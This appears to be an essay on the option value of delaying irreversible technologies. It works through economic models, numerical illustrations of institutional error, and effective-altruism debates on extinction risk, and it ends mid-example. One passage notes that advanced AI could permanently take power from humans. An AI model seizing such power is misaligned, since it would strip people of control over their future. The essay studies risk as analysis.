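# The option value of delaying technology when coordination and judgement are limited

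## The argument for delay and the model behind it

Some technologies have irreversible effects. An engineered organism released into the wild may spread too widely to be removed, and may drive other species extinct. A government or company in charge of such a technology can use it now, reject it permanently, or wait and decide later. Economists call the gain from being able to decide later *option value*, and have studied it since the 1970s, at first for decisions about wild land. Philosophers and writers on long-term strategy have since used the idea to argue for postponing dangerous technologies, including advanced artificial intelligence.

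Here, a *launch* is the step, such as deployment or release, after which nobody can undo a technology's main effects. A *delay* is any deliberate postponement of a launch, whether through a slowdown, a pause with an end date, or an open-ended moratorium. The argument for delay has five premises.

1. A launch may be irreversible.
2. Waiting is reversible. Whoever postpones a launch can still carry it out later.
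3. Knowledge about the technology's effects will improve during the delay.
4. Whoever decides later will use that knowledge.
5. Waiting costs less than the improvement in the decision is worth.

If all five hold, it is better to wait. Much of the argument's appeal comes from an asymmetry, since a person who waits can still launch later but a person who has launched cannot go back to waiting. This asymmetry is a reason to wait only if someone learns something in the meantime. Otherwise the later decision is the same as the earlier one, and the delay is only a loss. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, likewise states that delay gains nothing where further information cannot resolve our ignorance.

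### Irreversibility, lock-in and two kinds of risk

Some steps are harder to reverse than others, but every large social change has effects that later people cannot undo. If all such changes counted as irreversible, there would have been a reason to hold back the industrial revolution, and it is far from obvious that people at the time could have learned much about factories by waiting to build them. The argument for delay is therefore strongest when the possible harm is large and permanent and study can reveal it in advance. It is much weaker for a product that its maker can withdraw.

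*Lock-in* is a state of the world, good or bad, that later people cannot change. An irreversible launch can cause it, and so can a refusal that becomes permanent. The second premise therefore requires a delay that someone can end.

Delay also changes which dangers people face. *Background risk*, which some writers call state risk, accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance over ten years is about 9.6 percent, and a technology that would remove the danger cannot do so until it is deployed. *Transition risk*, or step risk, is the danger of taking a step, regardless of when it is taken. A launch with a 20 percent chance of disaster has that chance in any year, unless somebody uses the delay to make the launch safer or to discover that it would go wrong. People who favour a delay accept more background risk in the hope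 of less transition risk.

### From wild land to long-term strategy

The economist John Krutilla argued in 1967 that governments should protect places of natural beauty because markets give nobody an incentive to provide them. His argument directly inspired Arrow and Fisher (1974), who asked a narrower question in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, namely how much of a wild tract a planner should develop today if development is permanent and the planner will know more tomorrow. Henry did parallel work in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) and in a companion paper of the same year, where he described an "irreversibility effect".

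Dasgupta's *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics* (2017) gives a compact version of the Arrow and Fisher model, presented here with simplified symbols. A forest has size 1. Clearing it today brings a net benefit *b*. Tomorrow the planner finds out which of two states the world is in. The cleared land causes a loss *L* with probability *p* and brings a gain *G* with probability 1 − *p*. Tomorrow's result is positive on average, and the planner discounts it at rate *r*.

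If the planner could restore the forest at will, today's choice would depend only on whether *b* is positive. Since restoration is impossible, whatever the planner clears today stays cleared in the harmful state. In the good state the planner will clear the whole forest tomorrow anyway, so having started early makes no difference to tomorrow's gain. The expected value of clearing a share *D* of the forest today is therefore

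*D* × [*b* − *pL*/(1 + *r*)] + (1 − *p*)*G*/(1 + *r*)

and clearing today pays only if *b* is larger than *pL*/(1 + *r*). That threshold is the option value of leaving the forest alone. It equals the probability of the bad state times the discounted loss in that state. The size of the good outcome, *G*, has dropped out of today's decision altogether.

The planner in this model is indifferent to risk and maximises the expected result, as Dasgupta stresses. Burton Weisbrod (1964) introduced an older notion, also called option value, that does depend on risk aversion. It concerns what people would pay to keep, for example, a public park open even though they will probably never visit it. Partly to avoid confusing the two, economists came to call the Arrow and Fisher quantity *quasi-option value*, meaning the part of the gain from waiting that comes from learning something before deciding.

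They took some time to agree on what exactly the quantity was. Arrow and Fisher described it as a reduction in the net benefits of development, as Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, recounts, while others treated it as a shadow tax, the charge on development that would lead a planner who ignores future learning to the decision an alert planner would take. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, separated it from the ordinary value of information. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the definition in Hanemann's notation. Write V̂(0) for the expected value of holding off in the first period when the planner will learn the truth before choosing again, and V*(0) for the value of holding off when the planner will learn nothing. Then

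quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V*(0).

Both terms assume that the planner delays, so the quantity is the value of learning *given* a delay. It doesn't show whether delaying is a good idea. Early development has no matching term because V̂(1) and V*(1) are equal. A planner who has already developed everything has no choices left that the new knowledge could improve.

The same paper illustrates the size of the option value with a partly hypothetical calculation. A wild perennial relative of corn grows in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico, and breeders might one day use it to produce a perennial crop. Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation of the tract a one-in-four chance of yielding any benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion, and gave development a 90 percent chance of a benefit worth at most $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and only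 $0.763 billion for preservation, yet the option value was still $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore develop the tract only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, whereas a planner who ignored future learning would develop it for any positive difference.

Writers on long-term strategy took up option value later and used it more loosely. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and its wiki entry *Option value* (last edited by Caleb Maresca in 2023) records uses of the idea in arguments for reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), in choices facing the movement, and in career advice. The entry also warns that people commonly use the term without defining it. The usual argument about advanced AI is that the changes will probably be permanent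 and researchers are still learning about the systems, so extra time before the most powerful ones arrive lowers the chance of lock-in to a poor future.

The idea attracts people who think about humanity's long-term future because quasi-option value grows with *L*, the loss that learning would avert. If *L* is that entire future, almost any benefit forgone by waiting looks small. The argument works only if delay would avert that loss, or a fair part of it, and this assumption matters more when *L* is very large.

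### A worked illustration

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real technology. Suppose a technology has a 0.8 probability of being good and a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Launching it is worth +100 if it is good and −200 if it is harmful, and never launching it is worth 0. Waiting one period reduces the payoff by 10, whether or not the technology is then launched.

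| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 | 40 |
| Wait and learn nothing, then launch | 40 − 10 | 30 |
| Wait and learn the truth, then launch only if good | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 | 70 |

The quasi-option value is 70 − 30 = 40. As in the forest example, it equals the chance of harm times the size of the harm, 0.2 × 200. The net gain from waiting rather than launching now is smaller, 70 − 40 = 30, because it also accounts for the value lost to the delay.

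Writers have used "option value" for both 40 and 30. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the net figure in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), starting from financial options. In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. The widget sells for $200 now, and from next year will sell for either $300 or $100 forever, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth $600, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The option to wait is therefore worth $173.

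Anthony Fisher claimed in 2000 that this measure and quasi-option value were the same thing. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is the gain or loss from acting later without learning anything. In the illustration, the pure postponement value is 30 − 40 = −10. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 40 gives the net gain of 30.

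The two measures call for different decision rules, which Traeger (2013) works out in *What's the Option?*. With the Dixit-Pindyck value, the rule is to wait if it is positive. The quasi-option value must first be added to what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of still being able to launch later without new knowledge, compared with never launching. Here the simple option value is 30. Launching now is right only if its value exceeds the sum, and 40 is less than 40 + 30 = 70. Comparing the launch value of 40 with the quasi-option value of 40 alone would wrongly suggest a tie, because it leaves out the simple option value of 30.

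Launching at once can be the better choice even when quasi-option value is positive. If the cost of waiting in the illustration rises from 10 to 50, learning is still worth 40 to anyone who waits, but waiting is worth only 80 − 50 = 30, which is 10 less than launching at once. The economist A. Myrick Freeman once confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that the first is never negative but the second may well be. They supported this by quoting Arrow and Fisher's original paper, in which irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action and the planner then weighs those benefits against the costs as usual.

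Discounting alone can make acting now better than waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Doing it now is worth 1. Waiting to learn the return before deciding is worth 1.5 times the discount factor, so waiting is better only if a payoff one period away counts for more than two thirds of a payoff today.

Delay can also be worthwhile when the technology looks bad on present evidence. If the probability of harm in the illustration is raised to 0.5, launching now is worth −50, and a decision-maker with no prospect of learning would refuse. Waiting and learning is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, all of it from good technologies that an immediate refusal would have lost. Learning is worth most when launching and refusing look equally good on present evidence. With these payoffs, that happens at a probability of harm of one third,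 where learning is worth about 67 before subtracting the 10 lost by waiting. Learning is worth almost nothing to people who are already nearly certain either way, so a committed optimist and a committed pessimist about the same technology can agree that a delay would be a waste of time, the optimist because they would launch anyway and the pessimist because they would refuse anyway.

In all of these cases, the delay only sorts good technologies from harmful ones. Engineers may also use the time to make a harmful technology safe, which would be a separate benefit of waiting because it changes the payoffs.

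### Why free information cannot hurt

In the model, the gain from learning is never below zero. The reason is simple: a decision-maker who receives a finding can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. If they depart from the original plan, it is because the finding has made another choice look better. Averaged over everything they might find, choosing the best act after each finding cannot do worse than choosing one act for all of them. In symbols, with θ for the unknown fact and B(0, θ) and B(1, θ) for the results of refusing and launching,

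E[ max{ B(0, θ), B(1, θ) } ] ≥ max{ E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)] }.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which Fisher and Hanemann use in the 1989 paper to prove that option value is never negative.

However, the gain can be zero. Suppose the delay in the illustration produces a poor test, which gives a warning for half of harmful technologies and 40 percent of good ones. After a warning, the chance of harm rises from 20 to about 24 percent, and launching still has an expected value of about 29. A sensible decision-maker would launch with or without a warning, so the test is worth nothing and the delay loses 10. Graham-Tomasi states the general rule that the prospect of learning should not affect the original decision if one cannot find out that it was mistaken. Even alarming research adds nothing to quasi-option value unless some possible result would change what the decision-maker does.

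The guarantee also holds only for people who respond correctly to the finding. Someone who obeyed every warning from the poor test would end up with 28 before the cost of waiting, while someone who ignored the test would end up with 40. The guarantee assumes ordinary expected-value reasoning as well. In experiments, some people's willingness to take a risk depended on how they watched the uncertainty resolve, and Dillenberger notes that the standard model of decisions under risk cannot account for such preferences.

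The assumption that information is free also matters. Information usually takes money and effort to obtain, as Fisher and Hanemann concede in the 1985 note, and nobody should buy it for more than it is worth. They put more weight on the condition that learning must not depend on the irreversible act. Geologists learn whether an offshore field holds oil by drilling exploratory wells, whereas biologists can learn whether a forest plant has medicinal uses by studying it, and clearing the forest would teach them nothing about it. If development is the only way to learn, the case for doing some of it is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental decisions were more like the plant example, but they treated this as an empirical question. There is no reason to expect the same answer for every technology.

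### When more learning favours the less flexible choice

People who expect to learn more should stay more flexible only under certain conditions, which Epstein (1980) worked out in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. He compared decision-makers who start with the same beliefs and aims and differ only in how much they will learn before their second choice. He counted one source of information as better than another if every possible user would do at least as well with it.

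The conclusion always holds for an all-or-nothing choice. Better information does not change the value of the irreversible act, since that act ends all further choice, but it can raise the value of waiting and cannot lower it. So if waiting was best for someone who expected to learn little, it is also best for someone who expects to learn more. Epstein thought this result too trivial to be of much interest by itself, but it is the one that applies to a simple decision to launch or wait.

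Many real decisions are about amounts, such as how much land to pave, how many units to release or how fast to expand. For these decisions, Epstein found a condition that can favour either a larger or a smaller first-period amount when more learning is expected. The condition does not involve irreversibility, only how the benefit of slightly raising the first-period amount varies with the decision-maker's later beliefs. If that benefit is higher on average when later beliefs spread out towards certainty than when they stay in the middle (a *convex* relation), the prospect of more learning calls for a larger first-period amount. If the benefit is lower on average when beliefs spread out (a *concave* relation), the prospect of more learning calls for a smaller one. If the relation is neither convex nor concave, the answer depends on the particular source of information.

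In one of his examples, a planner divides land between farms and highways, and a highway can't be turned back into a farm. A planner who expects to learn more gives less land to highways today, as intuition suggests. In another, a person with a fixed sum of money must decide how much to save before finding out more about the return on a later investment. Expecting better information is a reason to save more, because money once spent is gone and saving keeps options open. It is also a reason to spend more today, because the savings will go further and the person can worry less about the future. Which effect is stronger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they grow richer. Expecting to learn more raises saving if this measure is below 1, lowers it if the measure is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly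 1.

Economists still disagree about how much this matters. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) concluded that expected scientific progress justifies using less of a possibly toxic substance today only if the decision-maker's "prudence" (how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them set resources aside) is more than twice their aversion to risk. They called this condition restrictive but plausible. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so flexibility can still be the right response when they fail. They thought the cases where flexibility is the wrong response were special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, traces one class of exceptions to people's unwillingness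 to shift consumption between periods. It also gives a condition that is easier to remember: expected learning favours flexibility if information is worth more to those who have kept more options open.

This matters for a regulator who must decide how much of a technology to allow each year, but not for a simple choice between launching and waiting. The regulator cannot conclude that it should allow less today just because we will know more soon. The right amount also depends on how much more people will be able to do with that knowledge later.

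### What the model takes for granted

In the two-period model, the same planner decides in both periods and changes only by learning in between. Real delays have several decision-makers, and the people who decide at the end are often different from those who decided at the beginning. Fujii and Ishikawa extended both kinds of option value to games in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions* and found that one standard result, that the Dixit-Pindyck value equals the expected value of information, no longer held.

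The model also assumes that the decision-maker's aims stay fixed. In the illustration, +100 and −200 are the same before and after the wait. Even with perfect evidence, a successor with different values might launch what the first decision-maker would have refused, or the reverse.

The figure of 70 also assumes that the later decision-maker reads the evidence correctly, launching in every good case and in no harmful one. It assumes control over the launch, because if a rival launches during the delay, the 20 percent chance of harm returns regardless of what anyone has learned. Finally, it assumes that someone can end the delay. All the positive value of waiting, 80, comes from launching a good technology afterwards, so a permanent delay is worth −10, which is 50 less than launching at the start.

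## When the later decision-maker may judge badly

The figure of 70 for waiting holds only if the later decision is always correct, and real institutions make mistakes in both directions. A *false launch* is the launch of a harmful technology after a delay, and a *false refusal* is the refusal of a good one after a delay. Which mistake is worse depends on how the technology looked before the delay.

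### Two error rates

Let *p* be the chance that the technology is good, *G* the gain from launching a good one, *L* the loss from launching a harmful one, and *c* the cost of waiting. Let *a* be the chance of a false launch when the technology is harmful, and *b* the chance of a false refusal when it is good. (In the forest example, *p* and *b* stood for other things.)

Launching now is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. After a delay, the institution launches a share 1 − *b* of the good technologies and a share *a* of the harmful ones, so waiting is worth

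*p*(1 − *b*)*G* − (1 − *p*)*aL* − *c*.

Subtracting the value of launching now shows that waiting is better if

(1 − *p*)*L*(1 − *a*) − *pGb* > *c*.

The first term is the expected harm that the delay prevents, and the second is the expected benefit lost to false refusals. With the illustration's numbers (*p* = 0.8, *G* = 100, *L* = 200, *c* = 10), the condition becomes 40(1 − *a*) − 80*b* > 10. If the institution makes no errors (*a* = *b* = 0), the left side is 40, which exceeds 10 by the net gain of 30 found earlier.

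Delay can remain worthwhile if the institution lets through up to 75 percent of harmful technologies but never refuses a good one, or if it refuses up to only 37.5 percent of good technologies but never launches a harmful one. If it makes both mistakes equally often, each rate has to stay below 25 percent. The person who obeyed every warning from the poor test, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, is well outside these limits.

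This condition applies when launching now beats never launching, that is, when *pG* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*. If the technology looks bad on present evidence, the alternative to waiting is to refuse it permanently, which is worth 0. Waiting is then better if

*p*(1 − *b*)*G* − (1 − *p*)*aL* > *c*.

With a 50 percent chance of harm, the condition becomes 50(1 − *b*) − 100*a* > 10, and the tolerances are roughly reversed. An institution that makes no false launches can refuse up to 80 percent of good technologies, while one that makes no false refusals can launch at most 40 percent of harmful ones. A mistake does little damage if it only repeats what people would have done without the delay. If they would have launched anyway, a false launch leaves them worse off only because they waited, but a false refusal deprives them of a good technology they would have had.

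If launching and refusing look equally good, as they do here when the probability of harm is one third, the two conditions coincide and both mistakes matter equally. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 0.85. So when learning is most valuable, waiting can be worthwhile even if the institution is rather bad at learning.

### What a failing institution does

People usually have a simpler doubt about an institution, which is whether it will use the evidence properly at all. Let *q* be the probability that it does. How large *q* has to be for waiting to be better than launching now depends on what the institution does otherwise. If it otherwise refuses regardless of the evidence, waiting is worth 70 with probability *q* and −10 with probability 1 − *q*, or 80*q* − 10 on average. That exceeds the 40 from launching now only if *q* is above 0.625.

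| What the institution does when it fails | Value of waiting if it fails (20% chance of harm) | Break-even *q* (20% chance of harm) | Break-even *q* (50% chance of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches regardless | 30 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Refuses regardless | −10 | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| Reads the evidence backwards | −50 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

When an institution uses the evidence correctly half the time and the chance of harm is 20 percent, a delay under its control is worth 50 if it launches the rest of the time, and 30 if it refuses. Delay is better than launching now in the first case and worse in the second. Whether to delay therefore depends on what the institution does when it fails to use the evidence correctly, as well as on how often it fails.

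A decision-maker's incentives give some indication of how it will err. A company whose rivals already sell something similar will tend to launch products it should hold back. A regulator is likely to hear a lot about a harmful product it approved and little about a good one it kept off the market, so it may refuse products it should approve. Misreading the evidence so badly that harmful products look safer than good ones requires something more unusual, such as the makers of harmful products paying for a large number of favourable studies.

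The table also shows why people who agree that an institution judges badly can still disagree about giving it more time. Someone who thinks the technology looks promising should worry most about an institution that refuses everything, while someone who thinks it looks dangerous should worry more about one that launches everything.

### Not knowing how competent the institution is

Usually nobody knows *q*. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and that a failing institution always refuses. A full delay is then worth 62 if *q* is 0.9 and −2 if *q* is 0.1. The average is 30, which is less than the 40 from launching now and the same as the delay would be worth if *q* were known to be 0.5.

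The results agree because the value of waiting rises linearly with *q*, so only the average of *q* matters, provided that *q* is independent of the stakes and nobody can cut the delay short. Under those conditions, uncertainty about an institution's competence neither strengthens nor weakens the case for delay once the average is fixed. The average already includes the possibility that the institution turns out to be excellent.

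It does matter if someone can stop the delay early. Suppose a short trial delay loses 2 in value and reveals which kind of institution this is, perhaps by giving it a smaller decision to which others already know the answer. If *q* is 0.9, the full delay goes ahead and is worth 62. If *q* is 0.1, the technology is launched at once and is worth 40. The average is 51, and subtracting the 2 lost to the trial leaves 49, which is 9 better than launching now and 19 better than committing to the full delay. This is quasi-option value again, except that the decision-maker learns about the institution instead of the technology.

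The trial adds much less when failure means launching regardless. The full delay is then worth either 66 or 34, and its average of 50 already beats launching now. The trial raises the average only to 51.

The advice after a failed trial can be uncomfortable. In the example, it is to launch a technology with a 20 percent chance of serious harm without further study, because an institution that refuses everything would prevent an expected loss of 40 but give up an expected gain of 80. If the chance of harm is 50 percent and the institution would launch whatever the evidence, the advice after a failed trial is to refuse the technology permanently. A full delay is then worth −10 on average, while a trial followed by permanent refusal if the institution fails it is worth 13. The second figure depends on the refusal holding, and such an institution is unlikely to respect a refusal made before it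 took over.

### Who reads the trial

The trial helps only if someone interprets it correctly and has the power to act on the result. If nobody can end the delay after a bad result, the trial reduces the value of the arrangement from 30 to 28.

Suppose someone does have that power but may misread the trial. If they interpret it correctly with probability *r* and otherwise draw the opposite conclusion, the arrangement is worth 17 + 32*r*, which beats launching now only if *r* is above about 0.72. Another trial could test whether their judgement is good enough, but someone would have to interpret that one too. This leads to a regress, in which each check on competence depends on the competence of the checker.

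The result is worst when the institution assesses its own trial. If it judges the trial as accurately as it judges everything else, an institution with a *q* of 0.9 recognises its competence nine times in ten, and one with a *q* of 0.1 wrongly passes itself nine times in ten. The value then falls to 29, slightly less than that of a full delay with no trial.

The regress can stop at a result that almost anyone can check. It is much easier to tell whether an institution published its findings by an agreed date than whether it understood a new technology. But trials with easily checked results tend to test easy tasks, so an institution may meet every deadline and still get the main decision wrong. It may also behave well in a small trial because little is at stake. The real decision will involve much more money and political pressure, which may make the institution's judgement worse.

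### When competence fails in the worst cases

So far *q* has not depended on whether the technology is good or harmful. Suppose instead that an institution always launches, whether the technology is good or harmful. It is right 80 percent of the time, far above the break-even of 25 percent for an institution that fails by launching. But it never prevents harm, so the delay loses 10.

The same can happen with the size of the harm. Let the loss from a harmful technology be either 20 or 380, with equal odds, so the average is still 200. If the institution stops every small disaster and no large one, the delay prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2. If it instead stopped half of all disasters regardless of size, the delay would prevent an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 200 = 20.

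Effective altruists have discussed this problem at length, mostly in relation to human extinction. People who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good might still want to prevent extinction, because it is irreversible, while survivors can decide later whether to spread through space or even to continue existing. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in 2014 that people who continue to exist always have the option of letting themselves die out. *The expected value of the long term future* makes the more guarded claim that "sufficiently unbiased descendants" could plausibly end an existence that had turned out to be harmful.

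The objection is that such descendants are least likely to exist where humanity would need them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, say that to decide better about settling space, later people would need better values, a better understanding of what settlement would be like, or a greater willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. To hold back, they would have to pass a threshold in all of these, and progress that stops short of it creates no option value. They might have to resist strong economic incentives, and they would have to coordinate well enough that no single group went ahead alone.

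The chance of passing every threshold like these falls quickly as more are added. If an institution has an 80 percent chance of passing each of three independent thresholds and launches whenever it misses any, *q* is about 0.51. That is sufficient in the illustration, where 0.25 is enough, but too low if the chance of harm is 50 percent, where *q* has to be at least 0.6.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people good enough to refuse to settle space for moral reasons would probably have settled it in a fairly good way anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option to hold back. They illustrate this with four equally likely cases and invented numbers. In a future run by indifferent actors, settling space is worth −100 on a moral view that gives priority to avoiding bad things, and −5 on a more balanced view.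 In a future run by good actors, it is worth −10 and +100 on the same two views. The good actors would hold back only in the case worth −10, which then becomes 0. The option removes 10 of the 115 points of harm, and the average over the four cases rises only from −3.75 to −1.25.

They also modelled the value of the future as uncertain, with a 90 percent chance of falling between −0.9 and 0.9 in arbitrary units, and found an option value of 0.07. If the value of the future followed a bell curve centred on zero, a later decision-maker who never erred would add about 0.22. On that assumption, bad decision-makers would reduce the option's possible value by about two thirds.

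*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor, 2018) makes a similar argument for people who care most about preventing suffering and other bad outcomes. Some effective altruists had claimed that later generations could always sort out the ethics, so such people should still make preventing extinction a top priority if they gave even a 1 to 20 percent chance to moral views on which a flourishing future matters most. Gloor thinks this assumes that careful, altruistic people will be in control. If they are, he argues, most of the worst outcomes will already have been averted. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events unexpectedly pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose their influence.

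Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, argues that the option to change course is valuable only if later people are both able to use it and motivated to do so when the future looks bad. The future of such people is likely to look good already, so they would probably have little use for the option. Rozendal adds that keeping the option open can also do harm, since a small group might make a false refusal by causing extinction when the future looks very promising.

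DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* mentions two ways people might lose the ability to change course: advanced AI could permanently take power from humans, or settlers could move so far apart in space that their civilizations can hardly coordinate. In both cases, knowing more about ethics would not help much. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several of these passages and asks why a world would be dystopian if its inhabitants were able and willing to stop and reflect.

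The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks because they read one another. Rozendal, for example, credits the argument to Brauner and Grosse-Holz and to people at the Effective Altruism Foundation. None of them measures how strongly bad outcomes correlate with bad decision-makers, either. The argument is sound if the correlation is strong, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is.

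### From preserving civilization to delaying a technology

The objection applies only partly to technology, first because the alternative to keeping the option is different. In the extinction debate, that alternative is extinction, which rules out all of humanity's bad futures along with the good ones. Survival therefore exposes later people to harms that extinction would have prevented, which a commenter on the 2023 post called "option disvalue".

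If a technology looks good today, the alternative to delaying it is launching it now, with the full risk of harm. An institution that launches every harmful technology after the delay does not increase that risk. In the illustration, even if harm and incompetence were perfectly correlated, delaying would lose at most the 10 lost by waiting, as long as the institution did not also refuse good technologies.

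The objection is much more serious for a technology that looks bad today. The alternative to waiting is then to refuse it, and every false launch causes harm that a lasting refusal would have prevented. With a 50 percent chance of harm and an institution that launches everything, waiting is worth −60. However, refusal is rarely as final as extinction. Later people can usually repeal a ban or rediscover the method, so refusing may leave them much the same choice as delaying.

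Whether bad outcomes coincide with bad decision-makers also depends on where the harm comes from. In the extinction debate, it comes mostly from the character of the people or machines in charge, so the two go together almost by definition. But a regulator's wisdom doesn't change how far an engineered organism will spread. If the danger comes from the organism's biology, there's no obvious reason why regulators should be worst at spotting it when it is greatest, and they might even find a large effect easier to detect than a small one.

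Other technologies are closer to the extinction case. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that people developed the technologies behind factory farming because they wanted meat, and the enormous harm to animals was a side effect. According to DiGiovanni, meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and were killing about 70 billion a year by 2020. Delaying these technologies for a decade to study them would have done little for the animals if the people who then decided were still indifferent to them. In general, people have the strongest motive to launch a harmful technology when they get the benefits and others suffer the harm. Weapons and surveillance tools raise the same problem, because the harm they do depends largely on who controls them.

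Even with an inanimate danger, some correlation is likely. Ordinary testing will reveal the obvious problems before anyone proposes a long delay. The remaining harms are those institutions find hard to see, and they may still be hard to see when the delay ends.

Gloor does not oppose delay in AI development. He lists "Buy more time to think" among the rules of thumb that seem useful both to people who care most about preventing suffering and to people who care most about a flourishing future. He also favours systems that people can correct after building them, since this gives them longer to notice flaws. One strategy he finds promising is to start with a limited AI system that would reduce the danger of an arms race without trying to embody human values in full, giving everyone longer to decide how to proceed.

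This is consistent with his objection. He fears a point of no return, after which better knowledge is useless because the people who would act on it have lost control. A launch is such a point, and a delay comes before it. Relying on wise people to appear after a loss of control is much worse than acting earlier, while people who care about the outcome still have some influence. Another commenter on the 2023 post asked for a new title for a similar reason, worrying that readers would mistake an argument about preventing extinction for an argument against option value in general. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, reports often hearing the general argument for waiting, and also making it. That argument depends on who will hold the power to launch when the delay ends. If the delay shifts power towards reckless or indifferent people, the objection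 applies again.

### How much of the argument survives

In the extinction debate, even the critics accept that some option value remains. Gloor makes three concessions. Some risk of very bad outcomes would remain even after long and careful reflection, so wise people could still have something to prevent. Later people will know more about the world, and a discovery could change which dangers look most important. Finally, if many people conclude after reflection that creating flourishing lives matters most, the future will probably contain more of what they value than it now seems to, so decision-makers' views and the quality of the future would be helpfully correlated. He concludes that option value becomes highly relevant once one gives reasonably large credence to such views, but that it can't support the whole case when that credence is small.

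Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that option value depends on what one is uncertain about. It is larger for someone who doubts their own moral views and expects later people to have thought the matter through, or who expects later people to understand the facts much better. But if the main worry is that later people won't be altruistic at all, leaving the decision to them gains nothing. A similar distinction applies to technology. A delay is more promising when people don't know what a new organism will do than when they know what a weapon will do but doubt the intentions of whoever will control it.

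An option that prevents only a small share of the harm can still be worth keeping if keeping it loses little. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's invented example, the option prevented about 9 percent of the harm. If a delay prevented the same share of the expected loss of 40 in the illustration, and caused no false refusals, it would be worth about 3.5. That would justify the delay if its other losses were 2, but not if they were 10. If *L* is the whole future of humanity, even 9 percent of the expected loss is enormous, but the example was not meant to estimate the real share, which could be one in a million.

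One can also try to improve later decision-makers. DiGiovanni recommends putting later generations in a better position to use what they learn, for instance by promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering. As a rough guide to what this is worth, raising *q* by 0.1 in the illustration adds 4 to the value of a delay if the institution would otherwise have launched regardless of the evidence, 8 if it would have refused regardless, and 12 if it would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the evidence. For an institution that fails by refusing, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the value of a delay from 30 to 46, which is enough to make waiting better than launching now. Whether institutions improve like this when they have more time is a separate empirical question.

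### Whose options a delay keeps open

The error rates *a* and *b* measure mistakes by the standards of the person deciding today. If a successor launches a harmful technology because they don't mind the harm, that therefore counts as a false launch. For example, a company that will bear none of the loss of 200 has an incentive to launch a technology it knows to be harmful. Better evidence will not lower *a* here, because the later decision-maker has made no factual error.

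Keeping humanity's options open therefore differs from keeping one's own options open. One commenter on the 2023 post thought the option value argument worked best for a single person keeping their own choices open, though even then the person might lose their ideals or become selfish. The commenter wrote that humanity as a whole might well choose the opposite of what the commenter would, such as accepting a risk of enormous suffering for the sake of enormous benefits, or punishing outsiders severely. As an example, the commenter said it would hardly be reassuring to hear that a machine that wants only to make paperclips was waiting until it had reflected on whether to make them green or blue.

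Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic. They think later people are much more likely to be indifferent to some of our concerns than to want the exact opposite, because there are so many things people might come to value. If so, an institution that reads the evidence backwards is the least likely of the failures in the table. They also point out that later people could serve our aims better than we could without sharing all of them. Someone who cares about only one thing might get more of it from successors who divide their efforts among three, if those successors are far more knowledgeable and capable. But this won't help with a harm that the successors don't care about at all, however capable they are.

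So two officials could agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about whether to delay it. Suppose both accept the numbers in the illustration. One expects trusted colleagues to make the later decision and values the delay at 70. The other expects opponents to make it and refuse whatever the evidence shows. This official values the delay at −10 and would rather launch now, which is worth 40. Agreeing on who will vote on the later decision might narrow their disagreement, but more research into the technology would not.

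## When several parties share the later decision

Waiting can be worth less to a group than to a person deciding alone, even if everyone reads the evidence correctly, because a member of the group may lose the later vote.

### A vote among three people

Suppose three people are considering a launch. Each will later learn whether they would gain 5 or lose 1 from it, with equal odds and independently of the others. Waiting does not change these amounts. Launching now is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 to each person. Someone deciding alone could wait and launch only if they learned they would gain, so waiting would be worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to them.

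If the three wait and then decide by simple majority, there are four possible results.

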